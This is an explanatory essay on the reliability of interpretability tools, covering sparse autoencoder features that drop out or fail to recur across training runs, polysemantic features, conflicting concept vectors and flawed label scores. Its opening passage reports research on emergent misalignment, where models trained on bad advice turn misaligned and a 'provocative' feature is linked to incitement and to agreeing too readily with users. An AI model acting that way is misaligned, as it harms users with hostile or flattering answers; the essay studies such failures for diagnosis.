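Raising a feature and lowering it can lead to different conclusions about whether it causes a failure. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, Dupre la Tour looked at features whose activation had fallen after training on bad advice. Raising the most effective one, which is most active where an assistant's reply begins, brought the misalignment score below 1% in all the misaligned models. But lowering many of the best repair features in the original model did little to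 make it misaligned. A feature that repairs a failure when raised may therefore be a safeguard whose absence alone doesn't produce the failure. An engineer who tested only the repair might blame the whole problem on the drop in that feature.

### Three descriptions of one feature

Dupre la Tour and Mossing call the feature they found in both models "provocative". They arrived at the name from three kinds of evidence, each of which suggests a slightly different meaning:

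| Evidence | What it contained | Meaning it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Words closest to the feature's direction | "outrage", "EVERYTHING", "screaming", "unacceptable", "utterly", "evil" | Extreme, mostly negative language |
| Web texts with the highest activation | Long arguments about policy, government and ideology | Heated political commentary |
| Answers when the feature was raised | Aggressive and incendiary rhetoric, often violent | Incitement |

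The word list comes from comparing the feature's direction with the directions the model uses to score each possible next word. It indicates which words the feature would promote if its contribution reached the output unchanged, but this feature is in a middle layer, and later layers transform its contribution. The web texts show only what activates the feature most strongly, and a collection with fewer political essays might have suggested another subject. The steered answers show an effect on the output, but at a strength the researchers chose.

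The inputs that activate a feature may not match its effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that features which detect a word in the input rarely promote that word in the output. In Gemma 2, a feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary". Raising it moderately had no clear effect, and raising it further made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". The word "hair" didn't activate a feature in layer 22, but raising that feature led to a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

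Arad and colleagues tested each feature once on a neutral prompt and discarded those that didn't make the words closest to them more likely. They report that this improved steering two- to threefold, but they got that figure by comparing their results with previously published scores for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Relative to their own unfiltered features, the best filter raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another.

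The name given to a feature affects how an engineer tries to repair the model. An engineer who relied on the web texts might search the training data for political essays, and one who relied on the steered answers might look for threats. Neither search would explain why the feature makes a model agree too readily with its users. The word list suggests a possible explanation, since "utterly", "embrace" and the fragment "unequiv" fit exaggerated approval as well as anger. Perhaps the feature responds to exaggeration in general, and most exaggerated text on the web happens to be hostile. One could test this by measuring the feature's activation on gushing praise and on calmly worded threats. If the praise activates it more, "provocative" is the wrong name.

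## Is the instability in the model or in the measuring tool?

If "provocative" turns out to be the wrong name, the mistake is in the label, and the model may be working as before. The tools that read activations can also create apparent faults, which are harder to recognise. When a feature disappears after someone rewords a sentence, the network seems to have lost a concept, but the SAE may only have stopped detecting it. Reading a single unit requires no fitted model, so a change in the crane unit is a change in the network itself. SAEs and concept vectors are fitted models, separate from the network, and have faults of their own.

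### A feature that loses its place

Many recent SAEs keep at most a fixed number of features active for each input. In a TopK SAE, the encoder gives every feature a score, keeps the *k* highest, and sets the rest to zero along with any negative scores. This design needs no penalty on the activations, but it makes each feature's activation depend on the other features' scores.

Suppose a TopK SAE with *k* = 3 processes the sentence "The crane lifted the steel over the harbour". The scores are 3.6 for machinery, 2.1 for harbours, 1.20 for steel and 1.15 for upward movement. Rewording the sentence changes the score for steel to 1.18 and the score for upward movement to 1.22. The score for steel has hardly changed, but its activation drops from 1.20 to zero because it is no longer among the top three.

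Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often features drop out in this way. They had a language model paraphrase short texts, checked the results by hand, and ran both versions through GPT-2 and an SAE. A feature's sensitivity is how often it is active on the paraphrase when it was active on the original. They trained SAEs with three dictionary sizes and three values of *k*. For rare features, which are active on 0.5 to 5% of activation vectors, average sensitivity was 0.645 with *k* = 32, 0.591 with *k* = 64 and 0.497 with *k* = 128. Dictionary size made almost no difference.

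A larger budget hurts because scores lie closer together further down the ranking. The last selected score and the first rejected one differed by less than 0.01 on 10% of the examples with *k* = 32 and on 54% with *k* = 128. Reconstruction improved over the same range, so an engineer who chose an SAE by its reconstruction error would pick the one with the least reliable rare features.

How far a feature's score lies above the cutoff also predicts whether the feature will drop out, with an AUROC of 0.728 in layer 8 and 0.747 to 0.850 in six other layers. The paper also reports that 94.1% of the features closest to the cutoff left the active set, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it. But these groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 text pairs, so they seem to include every selected feature, even those with negative scores, which were never active.

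The SAEs were also trained on the vectors of single tokens but tested on the average vector of a whole text. Features may therefore drop out more or less often in an ordinary audit, which examines one token at a time. Some features should drop out, since a feature for a particular word has nothing to respond to once the paraphrase replaces that word.

The repair adds a penalty during training for each feature *i* that is active on the original text:

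$$\max\big(0,\ \gamma - (a_i' - B')\big).$$

Here *a<sub>i</sub>*′ is the feature's score on the paraphrase, *B*′ is a smooth average of the eight scores just below the cutoff, and γ is a small margin (0.01). The penalty is zero if the feature's score is far enough above *B*′. On 1,712 text pairs that Huang and colleagues had not used to design the method, rare-feature sensitivity rose from 0.467 to 0.555, and reconstruction error barely changed. The repair also helped slightly in a Qwen model (0.929 to 0.946) but not in Gemma-2-9B (0.647 to 0.639), where fewer scores are close to the cutoff.

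Most of this improvement seems to come from features staying active more often on any text, regardless of its meaning. The share of features that stayed active on a paraphrase of the same text rose from 0.690 to 0.755. In the same paper's control, which used paraphrases of other texts, the share also rose, from about 0.45 to 0.51 (inferred from the reported differences).

An engineer can detect this fault without retraining anything by checking the feature scores before the SAE selects which features to keep. If a feature's score fell only from 1.20 to 1.18, the selection step dropped the feature, whereas a fall from 1.20 to 0.1 means that the activation vector itself changed.

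### Another seed, another dictionary

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features one to one to maximize total similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The proportion of shared features was 30% in an SAE with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B and 42% in one with about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

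A feature with a convincing label may not recur in another SAE. One unshared feature was labeled as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the label predicted its activations well. Its assigned partner in the other SAE activated on single characters inside longer words.

Good reconstruction does not guarantee stable features either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, SAEs for Gemma-2-2B came close to the reference on reconstruction, but in a design related to TopK, only 2.2% of the features met the same strict test for being shared. With 50 million tokens, 28.9% did. Features that match more loosely can respond to unrelated things. In one pair with middling similarity, the feature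 in the small-data SAE responded to medical topics and its partner to mathematical expressions and code. The 2.2% and 28.9% figures may also overstate how many features would reappear after retraining from different random weights. In two of the three pairs that the paper prints, both features have the same number in their dictionaries, which suggests that the runs began from the same random weights.

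Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature recurred. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. These features were more stable than those Paulo and Belrose found, partly because the test compared only decoder directions and presumably also because the dictionary was smaller.

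They then compared removing randomly chosen stable features from the reconstruction with removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number more than made up for the unstable features being active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44%). Removing the unstable features still did much less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The unstable features' labels mostly described surface details such as capital letters or word fragments. An engineer who blames a large failure on a feature that doesn't recur is therefore probably wrong, although an average over random sets can't rule out a rare failure that depends on one such feature.

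Together, the unstable features occupy much the same part of activation space in every run, so they aren't pure noise. But each SAE divides that space differently. Suppose one SAE has three features with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but no feature in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other. With a threshold of 0.7, all three features therefore seem to have disappeared. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in a toy network whose true concepts were known. The SAEs recovered the shared space but not the individual concepts inside it.

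The design of the SAE matters a good deal. In this table, explained variance is the share of the variation in activation vectors that the reconstruction captures:

| SAE type | Active features | Explained variance | Recur in at least 95% of runs | Recur in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
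| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The plain design described at the start is the most stable and the least accurate. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold instead of a shared budget, and it loses little accuracy. A larger *k* makes TopK features less likely to recur and less likely to stay active when the text is paraphrased.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any features recurred, but automatic labels could still score highly, so label scores alone would not have shown that the model had learned nothing.

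One remedy is to pool the features of several runs, discard near-duplicates, and build a new SAE from those that recur most. After brief further training, this SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, instead restrict the directions an SAE can learn. Their problem case was a network's class "rabbit", where the second most important feature in one run had no good counterpart in the next (the best match had a similarity of 0.58). In their design, the dictionary is

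$$D = WC + \Lambda.$$

Each row of *C* is the centre of a cluster of real activation vectors, each row of *W* holds non-negative weights that add up to 1, and Λ is a small correction, so every feature direction is close to a weighted average of real activations. On DINOv2, a large vision model, the average similarity between matched features was 0.927, compared with 0.542 for a TopK SAE, and reconstruction quality was almost the same.

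This agreement may come partly from a shared starting point. In the published pseudocode, each dictionary starts at the cluster centres, so runs that use the same centres start with identical directions. A stable dictionary can also be wrong in the same way every time. Fel and colleagues therefore made collages of known objects and measured how accurately the best single feature detected each object. Accuracy was 0.945 for their SAE and 0.814 for TopK, which is better evidence for their SAE than the agreement between runs.

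### When mixing concepts pays

Retraining doesn't expose a fault that the training data reward. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) shows that an SAE can become polysemantic because it is good at sparse reconstruction. In the paper's simplest case, an SAE has two features for three concepts, and its error on an input is the number of concepts it wrongly adds or leaves out.

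Suppose that among 100 photographs, 30 show a bird on water, 10 a bird alone, 5 water alone and 55 machinery. A dictionary with separate features for birds and machinery makes an error on each of the 35 photographs with water, and the other two dictionaries of single-meaning features do worse. A dictionary with a machinery feature and a combined "bird and water" feature makes only 15 errors, on the birds alone and the water alone. In general, adding concept *i* to the feature for *j* reduces the error if

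$$p_{ij}+p_{ijk} > p_j+p_{jk},$$

where each *p* is the share of inputs with exactly those concepts. Here the left side is 0.30 and the right side 0.10.

If an SAE has a combined feature for birds and water, it makes one error on a photograph of an empty pond, either missing the water or indicating a bird that isn't there. It may therefore indicate a bird even when the network stores birds and water along separate directions. An engineer can test for this by collecting photographs in which only one of the two concepts appears and checking whether the feature responds to each concept alone.

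The proofs assume that each concept is either present or absent and that concept directions are orthogonal, so they don't show how common the problem is in SAEs with tens of thousands of features. A larger dictionary doesn't completely remove the incentive to combine features, because a combined feature also needs only one active feature where separate features would need two.

Mencattini and colleagues also used the theory to judge existing measures of interpretability. If one SAE is both sparser and more accurate than another, they expect it to be more polysemantic. In TopK SAEs for Gemma, automatic label scores ranked it as less polysemantic in 89% of such pairs. They conclude that the label scores are unreliable. However, the theorem concerns the best SAE possible within given limits. An SAE that is worse on both counts may be poorly trained, and it could also be polysemantic.

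### Concept vectors that contradict each other

A concept vector belongs to one layer, so an engineer studying how a network uses the concept "striped" has to choose a layer or fit several vectors. Nicolson and colleagues found that the choice can reverse the conclusion. In a network trained on synthetic shapes, classifiers for shape concepts were more than 93% accurate at every layer tested. But the TCAV scores for "cross" indicated that crosses counted in favour of the class "solid red squares" at one layer and against it at the next.

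Concept vectors from two layers can mean the same thing only if adding the earlier layer's vector always has the same effect as adding the later layer's. The ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, usually prevents this. Raising a unit's input from 3 to 4 raises its output by 1, but raising it from −2 to −1 has no effect. Nicolson and colleagues prove that exact agreement requires a very special relation between the layers, and even vectors they optimised to agree did not. Vectors completely disagreed about the direction of an effect in only 5.5% of concept-class pairs on the synthetic shapes and 2.1% on ImageNet. Engineers can usually check for such disagreement by fitting vectors at several layers.

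Correlated concepts cause a different error. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on images in which triangles were the only red shapes. The vector for "red" then partly pointed towards "triangle", and red received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which doesn't depend on colour. The network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so they think it's unlikely that it used colour. But it could have, because red was a perfectly reliable sign of a triangle in this dataset and could have raised the class score without causing a mistake. Recolouring the triangles and comparing the class scores would show whether the network used colour.

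The counterexamples can also change what a vector means. For a melanoma classifier, vectors for clinical signs were only 50 to 65% accurate when Nicolson and colleagues used random skin images as counterexamples. Using images without the sign raised this to 60 to 75%, but the higher accuracy hid a problem. Comparing the vectors with each other showed that the one for regular blood vessels was most similar to the one for irregular blood vessels, although the two signs have opposite meanings. Both vectors probably distinguished images with visible vessels from images without them. Ramaswamy and colleagues had already shown that concept vectors are sensitive to the example set, and this case shows that changing the counterexamples alone can alter what the vectors represent.

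Even with well-chosen examples, the best direction for detecting a concept may be a poor one for steering. Suppose one unit responds to feathers and bright light, and another only to bright light. A classifier for birds subtracts the second from the first to cancel the light, giving a vector proportional to (1, −1). Steering along this vector also lowers the second unit's activation, which has nothing to do with birds. A pattern-based vector points from the average activation of the counterexamples to the average activation of the examples. If both sets are equally bright, it is (1, 0), and steering along it does not change the second unit. But if the birds were photographed in brighter light, the vector also includes the light.

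### A dog in a car mirror

Goldberg, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SuperActivators*, give an example in which concept vectors seem to show a model detecting something that isn't there. They ran a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror through a Llama model that accepts images, and mapped the concept activation of each patch. The vectors for "animal" and "person" both highlighted the dog, although no person was in the picture. Many patches of the car hardly activated the vector for "car".

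Most activations were uninformative in this way. The activations of patches that contained a concept largely overlapped with those of patches from pictures without it, and only the highest activations distinguished the two groups. Goldberg and colleagues therefore collect the activations of all patches labelled with a concept and set the threshold so that only a small share of them, often 2 to 10%, exceeds it. If 1,000 labelled patches show dogs and the share is 5%, 50 of them exceed the threshold. A picture counts as containing a dog if at least one of its patches reaches the threshold. In the mirror picture, this rule finds the animal and rejects the person.

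They measured detection with the F1 score, which is 1 if a method finds every occurrence and raises no false alarms. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, their rule scored 0.83, compared with 0.69 for asking the model directly and 0.55 for averaging over patches. On a set of texts labelled by emotion, it scored 0.46, compared with 0.37 for the best alternative, which reads a random token. The main comparison leaves out the most similar method, an ordinary threshold on the highest activation in each picture. Since the new rule also amounts to a threshold on the highest activation, much of the gain may come from using the maximum instead of an average.

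A weak "person" reading on a dog is poor evidence that the model has detected a person. The weak signal could still contribute to a wrong answer, because later layers also receive activations below the engineer's threshold.

### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

If a unit that detects pets is labeled "dog", it appears to misfire on every cat. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses such a unit to show why common scoring methods miss the labeling mistake. The six test pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit is active on the dogs and the cat.

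| Label | Share of active pictures that fit the label | Share of fitting pictures that are active | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

People who inspect only the most active pictures are using the first measure, which gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet". The second measure gives "dog" the same score as "pet". Only overlap, which Mu and Andreas used to measure how well their formulas fit, identifies "pet" as the right label.

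Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests. The first deletes half of the positive labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The second adds labels to make it too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures passed: overlap, F1, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve.

Measures based on the AUROC failed, and an example shows how this can happen. Suppose a unit is equally active on 10 of 1,000 inputs, and exactly those 10 have the concept. The AUROC is 1. Deleting half of the labels leaves five labeled inputs, which outrank 990 of the other 995 and tie with five, so the AUROC is still 0.997, but the overlap falls to 0.5. For a rare concept, the AUROC can therefore be excellent even when the label covers only half of the inputs that activate the unit. Passing both tests is necessary,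 but a measure that passes may have other weaknesses.

### Telling the two sources apart

Suppose that in the invented network, the bird feature of a TopK SAE drops from 3.4 to zero when the marsh photograph is mirrored. The engineer can retrain the SAE from five different starting points, find the feature with the most similar direction in each, and see whether it also drops. One or two retrained SAEs are not enough, since a feature that recurs in only half of all runs has a 25% chance of appearing in both, but only a 3% chance of appearing in all five. She should also include a different design, such as JumpReLU, because a crowded cutoff or a pair of concepts that always occur together can produce the same fault in every TopK SAE. The GPT-2 audit whose top feature changed between reruns used a single SAE throughout, so retraining the SAE would have added further variation.

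She can then bypass the SAE with a raw probe, a linear classifier trained directly on the activation vectors. The training examples need to include birds with and without water, and building sites with and without birds, or the probe will have the same faults as a badly chosen concept vector. If the probe's reading falls from 1.12 to 1.05 while the SAE feature falls to zero, the information is still in the layer.

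The remaining check is whether the output moves. She compares the wildlife score on both versions of the photograph, using the score and not just the answer, and then pushes the activation vector along the probe's direction to see whether the score follows. Random directions of the same length serve as the comparison. The results combine as follows:

| Retrained SAEs | Raw probe | Wildlife score | Most likely explanation |
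|---|---|---|---|
| Don't show the drop | Steady | Steady | The original SAE is at fault |
| Show the drop | Steady | Steady | The design or training data of the SAEs is at fault |
| Show the drop | Falls | Falls | The network responds differently to the mirrored bird |
| Show the drop | Falls | Steady | The network responds differently, but other units make up for it or the concept doesn't matter here |
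| Don't show the drop | Steady | Falls | The network has changed in some way that the bird readings don't capture |

In the last case, the SAE and the network are both unstable, for unrelated reasons. An engineer who stopped after retraining the SAE would dismiss the alarm as false and miss a real change in the network's behaviour.
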